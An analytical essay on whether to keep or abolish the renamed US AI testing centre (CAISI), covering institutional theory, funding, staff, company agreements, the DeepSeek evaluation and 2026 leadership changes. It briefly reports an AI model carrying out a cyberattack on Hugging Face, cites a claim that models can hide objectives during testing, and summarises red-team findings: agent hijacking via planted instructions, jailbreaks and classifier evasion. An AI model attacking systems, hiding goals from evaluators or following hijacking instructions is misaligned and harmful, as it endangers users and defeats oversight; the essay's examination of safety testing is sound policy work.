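# Keeping or abolishing an AI safety body whose mission has been changed

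## What conversion means, and the arguments for keeping or abolishing a converted body

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and shares what it learns with the rest of government. The United States set one up inside the Commerce Department in 2023, and Britain has another. Both still operate, under new names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American office (here called the US centre) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Both governments also changed their office's priorities, and the people who had wanted such institutes must now decide whether the changed ones are worth defending.

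Members of Congress may have to vote on whether to keep the US centre. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make permanent an office that by November had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. But voting against the bill would withhold protection from the main federal body that tests AI models before their release. The centre's staff must decide whether to stay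 or resign, and campaigners must decide whether to use their limited influence on the centre's budget or on something else.

### Conversion, drift and layering

*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines conversion as political actors redirecting an institution or policy towards purposes beyond its original intent. A converted public body stays in place, often with the same legal basis, but its purposes change. Political scientists distinguish conversion from drift and layering. Drift happens when rules stay the same while circumstances change around them. For example, the US minimum wage is not linked to inflation, so it loses value every year that Congress leaves it alone. Layering happens when legislators add new rules without removing the old ones.

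A testing institute can undergo more than one of these at once, and the remedies differ. The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A flat budget while AI is progressing fast looks like drift, whether or not anyone intended it. More money would fix that, but it would not undo conversion, and could make it worse if the new purpose is bad.

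The new purpose need not be bad. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, traces the German system of vocational training to an 1897 law passed by an authoritarian government that wanted to weaken the labour movement by supporting independent artisans as a counterweight. By the late twentieth century, the same system had become central to cooperation between employers and unions. A union leader in 1897 who judged the system by its founding purpose would have wanted to abolish it, but later union leaders would have regretted its loss.

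Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their *Introduction* to a collection on rich democracies, complained that scholars tended to treat every change as a minor adjustment that left the system intact. To tell deep changes from shallow ones, they asked separately whether a change is abrupt or incremental, and whether it results in continuity or a break with the past. An abrupt change can still end in continuity, which they call "survival and return", and a series of small changes can end in a break, which they call gradual transformation. People who defend a converted AI institute are in effect predicting survival and return, while those who would close it expect gradual transformation. In the first year or two the evidence may fit either forecast, and a change of name does little to show which is right.

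The German case only partly supports the defenders. Core elements of the training system survived two world wars, several changes of regime and foreign occupation. But Thelen also found that the most important revisions came between those upheavals, through small adjustments as new coalitions took the system up. That pattern may well not carry over to a small government office, since she was studying a national system with employers and unions organised around it. If it does, a change of government will bring the old institute back only if some group with power wants it.

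### Four claims for keeping the body

The case for keeping a converted body consists of four claims. They depend on different facts, so one can be true of a given body even if the others are false.

Legal authority is the most obvious reason to keep a converted body. Defenders can say that the body holds powers or duties which a successor could obtain only through new legislation, and that legislation is slow and uncertain. The US centre mostly lacks such powers, so defending it on this ground means relying on authority that Congress might grant it one day. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. It is part of the Commerce Department, but when the department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre played only a peripheral part in the decision,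 even though it had tested the technology days earlier.

Even where the powers are real, whoever controls the body controls them. Hacker and colleagues' example of conversion is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade, and used the law against the unions. So the claim about legal authority needs a second condition, that the powers are hard to turn against the purpose legislators wrote them for. Stronger powers make the body more valuable to a government that restores it, but they also let a hostile government do more damage in the meantime.

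The claim about staff depends on qualified people being scarce. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more at private companies, FedScoop reported. The US centre already has some of these people. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing and research continue much as they did under the Biden administration.

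That is decent evidence that a working team survived the conversion. But the team is a reason to keep the body only if it stays until someone can make better use of it, and if its members would be hard to gather again elsewhere. Both conditions are open to doubt. Kratsios spoke of bringing in talented people for "tours of duty", and if most experts leave after a couple of years, the body preserves a place to hire into, along with whatever methods and records they pass on. The people most committed to the original mission may also be the first to leave.

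Relationships with AI companies matter more to a body that depends on voluntary access than to one that can compel it. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with the US centre since the Biden years, and OpenAI has discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. These relationships have therefore survived at least one change of government and of name. Defenders of the centre need to show that the companies would stop cooperating if a different office asked, and there is little evidence of this. A company might support the centre because it trusts the people there, or because it would rather deal with a civilian tester than with national-security officials who could delay a release. Hindustan Times cites analysts who expect companies to worry about such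 delays. A company with the second motive would support the centre for as long as it remained the milder option, but that support wouldn't guarantee thorough testing.

Access also has to produce results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The US centre may have found some that the companies chose not to list. Still, an outsider could use such findings to judge whether a relationship is worth preserving, and by that measure the American one does poorly.

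The last consideration is the shell, meaning what remains of a body when its original work has stopped: the statute if there is one, the budget line, the posts, the agreements and the name. Defenders claim that a later government can revive a shell faster and more cheaply than it can found a new body. Obernolte made a version of this argument in a hearing covered by MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, where he said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and called for a long-term mission and continuity. His argument is strong for technical work, where each year's results are most useful when compared with the previous year's.

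Keeping a converted body for later revival is worthwhile only if a later government wants the original work done, the body lasts until that government arrives, and reviving it saves significant time compared with starting afresh. How often closed or hollowed-out agencies come back is an empirical question. Defenders of this argument tend to leave out that keeping the old body makes it harder to create a new one. A legislator who proposes a new testing body while the old one still has a name and a budget will hear that the country already has one.

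### The argument for abolition

Authors who call outright for abolishing a converted AI institute are hard to find, so the case for abolition given here is reconstructed from criticisms of the renamed institutes. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) interprets the American renaming as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the American and British renamings as part of a common movement away from checking for catastrophic risk before release, although it adds that each change had its own cause. Neither criticism amounts to a case for closure, and Seth and Sankarapu would rather extend the existing voluntary testing arrangements than build new institutions.

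Critics who want to abolish a weak body need a reason why it would be worse than no body. A useless office wastes $10 million a year, which is trivial in a federal budget, so they have to argue that the office does harm by existing. Two older lines of research suggest how that could happen.

Christina Boswell's *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008) distinguishes three uses of expert knowledge in government. An organisation uses knowledge instrumentally when it wants to improve what it does. It uses knowledge to legitimise itself when being seen to consult experts strengthens its standing and its claim to money or jurisdiction. It uses knowledge to substantiate when expert findings lend authority to a policy it already prefers. Critics have this last use in mind when they say that an expert body exists to endorse decisions already taken. Boswell expects to find it where people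 contest the policy but agree that evidence should settle the matter. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI testing.

Boswell's case study was the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research that would improve EU policy. She interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten and sat in on three meetings. Few staff outside the small group that ran the network knew its studies. One study, on asylum reception, came out after the relevant directive was already in force. The Commission also sent members of the European Parliament glossy brochures about the network, with cover letters from its director general. Boswell acknowledges that she picked a directorate and a policy area where she thought symbolic use was especially likely. The case therefore shows that an official research body can work this way, but it is little evidence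 of how many do.

Boswell also lists signs that distinguish these uses, and one of them, how an organisation publicises its experts' work, creates a difficulty for the abolitionist. An organisation that wants legitimacy from its experts will publicise them widely, and one that wants support for a policy will publicise the findings that help. Hindustan Times reported that in 2026 administration officials told the US centre to stop issuing public reports. A government that wanted the centre for legitimacy would be unlikely to hide its work. The order fits better with private, instrumental use, or with a struggle inside the administration over who controls testing. The use could still become substantiating if officials later released favourable assessments and withheld the rest.

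*Institutionalized Organizations*, by John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), explains how a body can lose its substance without anyone intending or noticing it. The paper starts from the gap between an organisation's formal structure (its offices, posts, programmes and stated goals) and its daily work. Schools, hospitals and government agencies produce things that are hard to measure, so they survive largely by having the structure that people expect. Close inspection would expose the places where structure and work do not match, so these organisations tend to separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid data on results, goals become vague, and evaluation turns into ceremony. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but do not promise to cure them. Decoupled organisations depend on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which insiders and outsiders assume that people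 are doing their jobs and politely overlook signs that they are not.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that even well-designed tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. An outsider who reads that an institute has "evaluated" a model therefore has little way to judge what the evaluation was worth. The institute could go on counting evaluations long after they had stopped influencing anything.

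But decoupling can also support the case for keeping a converted body. If an office's daily work can differ from its formal structure, a government can rename the office and rewrite its mission while the specialists carry on testing roughly as before, which is what Transformer's sources say happened in Washington. Meyer and Rowan's theory also applies to bodies that have not been converted, so a new institute with a flawless founding statute would face the same pressures within a few years.

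Put together, these accounts give a mechanism for what one may call false assurance, meaning confidence that someone has examined a risk when nobody has, or when the findings had no effect. It takes three steps:

1. An audience trusts the body.
2. The body no longer scrutinises the policy in question.
3. The audience relaxes its demands as a result.

If any step is missing, the body may be useless but it is not doing this particular harm.

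How much people trust a converted body is an empirical question, and the answer varies by audience. The US centre's existence will not much reassure a specialist who follows the news about its missing director, but it might reassure a state legislator or a foreign ministry with less time. Researchers in financial auditing have long studied a similar gap, between what auditors can verify and what readers of company accounts believe they have verified. Press reports about a converted body's lost independence narrow that kind of gap without abolishing the body, so abolitionists have to explain why exposure would not be enough. One possible explanation, from Meyer and Rowan, is that outsiders often have their own reasons to go on believing.

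Political theorists use a test for accountability that helps in assessing the loss of scrutiny. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws on Bovens to say that someone must be able to observe what the overseen party does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. A centre that tests models in private may well meet the first requirement, but it falls short on the other two if no company or department has to answer its findings. Scrutiny can therefore fail while the testing remains excellent, which is roughly what Transformer found at the US centre in 2026.

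The weakest part of the argument is the claim that demands relax, because it is a claim about cause. Supporting it would require something like a legislature dropping its own testing requirement and citing the federal centre's existence as the reason. The best-documented reaction so far suggests the opposite. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Obernolte said that the attack underscored the urgency of the centre's mission and that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. He, at least, treated the existence of a small and weak body as a reason to ask for more. But he is only one sympathetic legislator, and he may be unusual in having a bill to promote.

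### What comes after abolition

Whether abolishing a body is worthwhile depends on what follows. In the simplest case, nobody takes over the testing. The public then loses whatever the staff were finding, and the only gain is that the absence of testing becomes visible. That gain outweighs the loss only if people notice the absence, press for something better, and succeed before the lack of testing does harm.

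In a transfer, another agency takes over the functions. The US came close to this in 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on model testing. Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the order directed a new group to do work the US centre was already doing, and that analysts doubted findings would still reach the public and outside researchers if security agencies gained more control. Such a transfer could preserve the testing, perhaps with more influence over decisions than the centre ever had, but end what remained of public scrutiny. The false assurance might also continue under the new agency.

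Abolitionists presumably want the old body replaced by a new one with a clear mission, legal powers and protection from interference. The small size of the US centre supports their case. If Obernolte is right that the work needs close to $100 million a year, a properly funded successor would have to find most of its money and people anyway, and inheriting a $10 million office would save it only a modest part of the effort. But the government that converted the old body will usually also decide whether to create a new one and how to design it. Legislators can guard against this by creating the successor before closing the old office. If the closure comes first, campaigners have to accept whatever that government puts in its place.

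## The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI: what survived the change

In its first nineteen months, as the AI Safety Institute, the US centre signed agreements with two AI companies, published its first tests of their models and set up a taskforce with several other departments. Comparing that record with the centre's work as CAISI, up to May 2026, is one way to check the four claims for keeping a converted body.

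### The first nineteen months

The Biden administration announced the institute on November 1, 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would help the department carry out the work assigned to it by the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier that week. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement science and technical standards. On February 7, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, as the first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

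On August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the institute's first agreements with companies. Each memorandum promised the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest ways to make them safer, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

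The institute published its first pre-deployment evaluation on November 19, 2024. It had worked with the British institute to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the results in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with an earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models.

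In biology, the Americans found that the model did about as well as the others on multiple-choice research questions and mostly well below human experts, but sometimes beat the experts when it could use bioinformatics software. It solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 14. On tasks in which an AI agent tries to improve a machine-learning model, it scored 57% and the best comparison model scored 48%. The safeguards did worst, with most publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse) getting past them. The institutes called all these findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

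Anthropic received these findings before it released the model on October 22, and the public could read them four weeks after the release. The institute had no power to delay the release until the safeguards improved, and its report did not recommend for or against release. The original institute was never a regulator, although critics of the later conversion sometimes write as though the government had turned a regulator into a promoter. Its successor should therefore be compared with a small testing team that gave advice and sometimes published it.

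The team repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1 in December, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. By then the institute also chaired a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's November 2024 notice, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, describes joint research on nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. The institute's work was therefore already moving towards national security before Trump returned to office.

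### The old remit and the new one

On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI. The table compares these tasks with the founding announcement, Akin Gump's summary of it, and the 2024 agreements and taskforce.

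| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; voluntary standards with industry |
| Tests of American models | Voluntary agreements; access before and after release | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests for national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
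| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention |
| Discrimination and privacy | Guidance on algorithmic discrimination and privacy-preserving AI | No mention |
| Foreign models | No mention | Tests of adversaries' systems, including for backdoors; studies of their adoption and of international competition |
| Other federal agencies | Chair of the TRAINS taskforce | Joint work with the defence, energy, homeland-security and intelligence agencies |
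| Outside partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry's main point of contact in government |
| Other countries | Work with allied institutes to align their approaches | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; American dominance of AI standards |

Testing of American models changed little. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported at the time that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue under an administration that favoured light regulation. The new centre's remit lost the parts furthest from weapons and hacking, and gained foreign models. The word "safety" does not appear in any of its six tasks, which use "security" instead.

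Two of the changes could affect the testing itself. The first is Lutnick's request that the centre concentrate on demonstrable risks, for which he gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This is sensible advice to a small team if read loosely, but read strictly it rules out research on dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, where early warning would be most useful. For instance, the 2024 evaluation of Claude measured how well the model could improve other AI models, an ability that matters mainly because of what it might lead to. Lutnick's examples don't include this ability, but they don't exclude it either.

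The other change is the instruction to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. The centre now tests American models and also argues abroad against rules for the companies that make them. If it found a serious danger in one of those models, a foreign government could cite the finding as a reason for regulation that the centre is supposed to oppose. The founding remit did not create this conflict, although the old institute did have some interest in commerce. Nextgov notes that it had talked to allied countries about a level playing field for private companies.

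Lutnick's main reason for the change was that governments had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This is hard to believe as a complaint about the institute, because its agreements were voluntary and Anthropic had sold a model whose safeguards failed most of its tests. Lutnick may have had in mind the planned work on AI-generated content and discrimination, but he did not say so. Carvao found his language somewhat contradictory, since he freed innovators from national-security standards and then promised to keep their systems secure by those standards.

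Lutnick's department also wanted to use its scientific expertise to understand what American and foreign AI systems can do and to find vulnerabilities in them. This was a better argument for the change than the one he led with. Government employs people who know about weapons and intelligence, so it has more of an advantage in this work than in, say, watermarking images. A supporter of the original institute could accept the narrower focus for that reason and still object to the diplomatic task.

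### Legal authority: what belongs to NIST

The claim about legal authority does poorly in the American case, because almost all the relevant authority belongs to NIST.

NIST would keep its statutory functions if the Commerce secretary closed CAISI. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing, summarises some of these functions, which include keeping the national standards of measurement, providing methods for making measurements that agree with them, and ensuring that they are compatible with other countries' standards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists further statutes that cover reference data and voluntary product standards. NIST would also keep the Information Technology Laboratory and its separate AI programmes.

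The centre has no comparable law of its own. Biden's executive order prompted its creation, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute kept operating, which suggests that NIST's general authority was enough to sustain it. The centre's later assignments come from Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, points out that the plan recommends actions to agencies but does not legally bind them. A bill reproduced by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor would give the centre a statutory basis by directing NIST's director to "establish" it, although it already exists.

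So abolishing the centre before such a bill passes would remove little legal authority. A later Commerce secretary could set up a new testing team inside NIST under the same statutes, without a vote in Congress, as long as there was money for it. This weakens the case for keeping the centre, but it also means that closing it would achieve less, since a hostile administration could just as easily build a replacement that suited it.

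CAISI chairs the TRAINS taskforce, which had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's later note on its announcement of the taskforce. CAISI's memoranda with companies name it as the body that receives their models. These arrangements are useful and survived the renaming, but others can end them without changing any law. Congress has come closest to recognising the centre by funding it.

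### Staff and money

The centre's $10 million for fiscal 2026 came out of $55 million that Congress gave NIST for its work on AI, according to ARI (2026), a letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than twenty other organisations. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal government technology. IFP reports that the loan covers both fiscal 2025 and 2026, and puts the centre's working budget for 2026 at about $15 million.

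The loan was made for the old institute, but it provided about a third of the centre's money in 2026 and helped its testing work continue through the change. The loan's stated purposes were to develop best practices for managing risk, assess models' dual-use capabilities (those that serve both peaceful and harmful ends) and help federal agencies adopt AI securely. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30. If Congress repeats the $10 million appropriation and nobody replaces the loan, the centre will lose a third of its budget without a vote to cut it.

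Headcounts are harder to establish than budgets. Transformer reports only that the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff and almost six times its funding. IFP's cost model uses about $350,000 a year for each employee, including overheads, plus roughly 30% for other costs such as contractors and computing. By that rough estimate, $15 million pays for about 33 people. The true number could well be higher, since the centre may pay less than IFP assumes or borrow staff from other agencies.

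Some of those people joined early on. In 2024 Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, along with four other senior staff (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He still held the post in 2026, which is the clearest sign that expertise survived the conversion, though one senior researcher staying is little evidence of how many of the engineers did. The directorship was less stable, and the White House removed a new director in April 2026 after four days.

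The administration appears willing to fund the centre. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration then asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, an increase of about $16 million. According to the House Science Committee, about $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and to promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". The request also includes 34 new posts for AI work in the part of NIST's budget that contains the centre. If most of them went to the centre, and the estimate of 33 staff is about right, its staff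 would roughly double.

More than two-thirds of the new money would therefore pay for work similar to the old institute's. It is less clear whether the remaining $5 million would, because a single budget line covers both technical publication and the promotion of American values. Since publication halted in June, it is also unclear what the publication money would pay for. The increase would come as the administration seeks to cut the budget of the centre's parent agency, NIST, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, but funding for biotechnology measurement would also fall by a third, from $57 million to $38 million. The centre may need the lost expertise, because biosecurity is one of its three named priorities.

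IFP argues that even $27 million is too little. It estimated that a limited version of the centre, able to do basic tests and standards, would cost $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one $84 million. IFP advocates a bigger centre, so it has reason to aim high, but it based the figures on staffing at comparable organisations and published its method. It estimates that the centre has been running on little more than half of what the limited version needs. This is relevant to the claim about staff, because a team that small can lose most of its knowledge if a few people resign.

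IFP also describes a way to fund the work without CAISI. NIST's leaders could pay for a testing team from the agency's main research account, which holds around $1.1 billion. IFP estimates that they have discretion over roughly 70% of it. Congress's $10 million is useful to CAISI's defenders mainly because it makes the work harder for NIST's leaders to drop.

After CAISI's mission changed, the ARI letter asked Congress to maintain and then increase its funding, partly on the basis of the administration's AI Action Plan. The signatories include groups that work on severe AI risks, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, as well as the software company Workday and a software industry association. It would be difficult to assemble such a broad coalition for a new body with a more contentious mission.

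### What access to companies produced

On September 12, 2025, three months after the renaming, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the American and British institutes. These accounts are the best public evidence that the centre's access led to changes in products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The centre's team had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws. At first they thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined them with agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions planted in material an AI agent reads divert it from its task. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems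 the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

This is a strong result for a small team. It took skill in both conventional hacking and machine learning, and it came in July 2025, after the conversion. But the team found the flaws in a product that was already public, so the case is better evidence for keeping testers with continuing access than for pre-deployment evaluation.

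In the same account, OpenAI credits the British institute with the work on biological misuse. British testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August, and in response OpenAI changed its product, its enforcement and the training of its filters. The testers had more access than an ordinary attacker would, including to versions of the models with some protections removed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of its classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Government testers worked on several versions, some before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. One was general enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to fix the underlying weakness, instead of patching the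 single attack as it normally would. But Anthropic does not separate most of the American findings from the British ones, so its account is better evidence for government testing in general than for the US centre.

Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributed security improvements at the two companies to the centre's research, done in partnership with the British. It opened by citing the task that Trump had given the centre in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The new administration was presenting as its own the results of access it had inherited, since the agreements with both companies dated from August 2024, under Biden, and the notice itself acknowledges that the centre had been helping developers for a year.

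Both companies had an interest in publishing these accounts, which could make them look like firms that welcome scrutiny, and both could choose which flaws to disclose. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing flaw in its own product or to credit a government team with finding it. The accounts also indicate that the US team could find serious flaws in 2025. The companies' 2026 documents contain no American findings, either because the team may have been finding fewer flaws by then or because the companies may have been publicising fewer.

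In 2024, NIST itself reported that jailbreaks defeated the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025, American companies published the details of their products' weaknesses on their own websites, and NIST linked to those pages. The testing continued as before, but the companies gained more control over what the public learned from it.

In May 2026 the centre reached further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The new agreements are evidence for the claim about relationships, because these companies chose to sign with the converted body. The number of evaluations is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how long each test took, how much access the testers had, or whether a company changed anything afterwards. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section describing the new agreements from its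 website that same month, without explanation. The removal stops outsiders from checking what the companies promised, though it does not cancel the agreements.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The AI Action Plan required the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. On September 30, 2025, the centre released its first large report of this kind, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The press release contains plenty of sound technical work and plenty of promotion, so the report is a good test of whether such work can survive in a promotional publication.

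According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. Private benchmarks are valuable because a developer cannot train a model on questions the developer has never seen.

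The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber work, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. In simulated environments, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When given a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

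Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates", that DeepSeek trails far behind, and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The first two claims exaggerate a real finding. The third is a policy judgement that 19 benchmarks cannot settle. A model can be easy to jailbreak because its developer invested little in safeguards, wherever that developer is based. In November 2024, the same office found that most public jailbreaks worked on an American model. That finding is not directly comparable with the DeepSeek result, because the testers used different methods and models, but together they suggest that weak safeguards are not a specifically foreign problem.

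The claim about cost is weaker. The press release states that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match performance, and that the technical report explained this choice and acknowledged its limits. The press release's heading presents this single, qualified comparison as a general difference between the two countries' models.

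The release lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, then reports that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Both can be true if DeepSeek started from a low base, but the release gives no American figure for comparison. The rapid growth is also a reason for concern about DeepSeek's security, and it fits poorly with a story of American dominance.

In each case the framing is exaggerated, but there is no sign that anyone altered the measurements. The centre's later publications support that reading. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 found the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to NIST. It also found that V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. A team that wrote only what its minister wanted would have struggled to publish the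 second finding, given what he had claimed seven months earlier. The centre took similar care in December 2025, when NIST (2025) warned readers not to compare new scores for Chinese censorship with those in the DeepSeek report, because the set of questions had grown.

A report can therefore combine technical work and promotion without distorting the numbers, at least for a while. The promotion mainly harms readers who read only the summary. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) reported that the document described Chinese models as "adversary AI", so its readers received the administration's term as part of the finding. Readers abroad, whose governments the centre is also supposed to lobby, have some reason to discount the whole document, including the hijacking and jailbreak results they could use.

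Politics had more influence over which models the centre wrote about. Its published evaluations from 2024 covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its most prominent ones since cover models from DeepSeek. A government can redirect a testing body this way without changing any results, so someone who checked only the quality of the reports would not notice.

The centre has also gained a defender because of this work's promotional value. In June 2026, after news of the halt to its public reports, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and credited the DeepSeek reports in particular with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He did not mention the flaws the centre had found in ChatGPT Agent.

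## The US centre loses its director and its public reports, April to December 2026

Budd's letter reached the White House in the middle of a bad year for the centre. Between April and November 2026, the White House removed one director, another resigned, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and President Trump put a new task force in charge of coordinating AI policy. The staff kept testing models until at least July. The centre's defenders therefore have to say how much a working team is worth when the government largely ignores it.

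By March 2026, the centre had settled into the role Lutnick gave it. A March 27 presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities presumably belongs under the last two.

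### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April. Four days later, the White House asked him to resign. According to the Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that some officials also linked the removal to the administration's feud with the company. Several outlets report the removal, but the accounts of the motive rely on unnamed sources.

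If the Post was right about the motive, the removal weakens the claim about staff. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do it at the few companies that build them. Ruling out candidates from one of those companies shrinks the pool of recruits, and candidates from the others may wonder whether their employer will be next to fall out with the White House.

Chris Fall took over about a week after the Post's story. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had experience managing public science but was not a specialist in testing AI. On July 20, the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned after about three months in the job, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became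 acting director.

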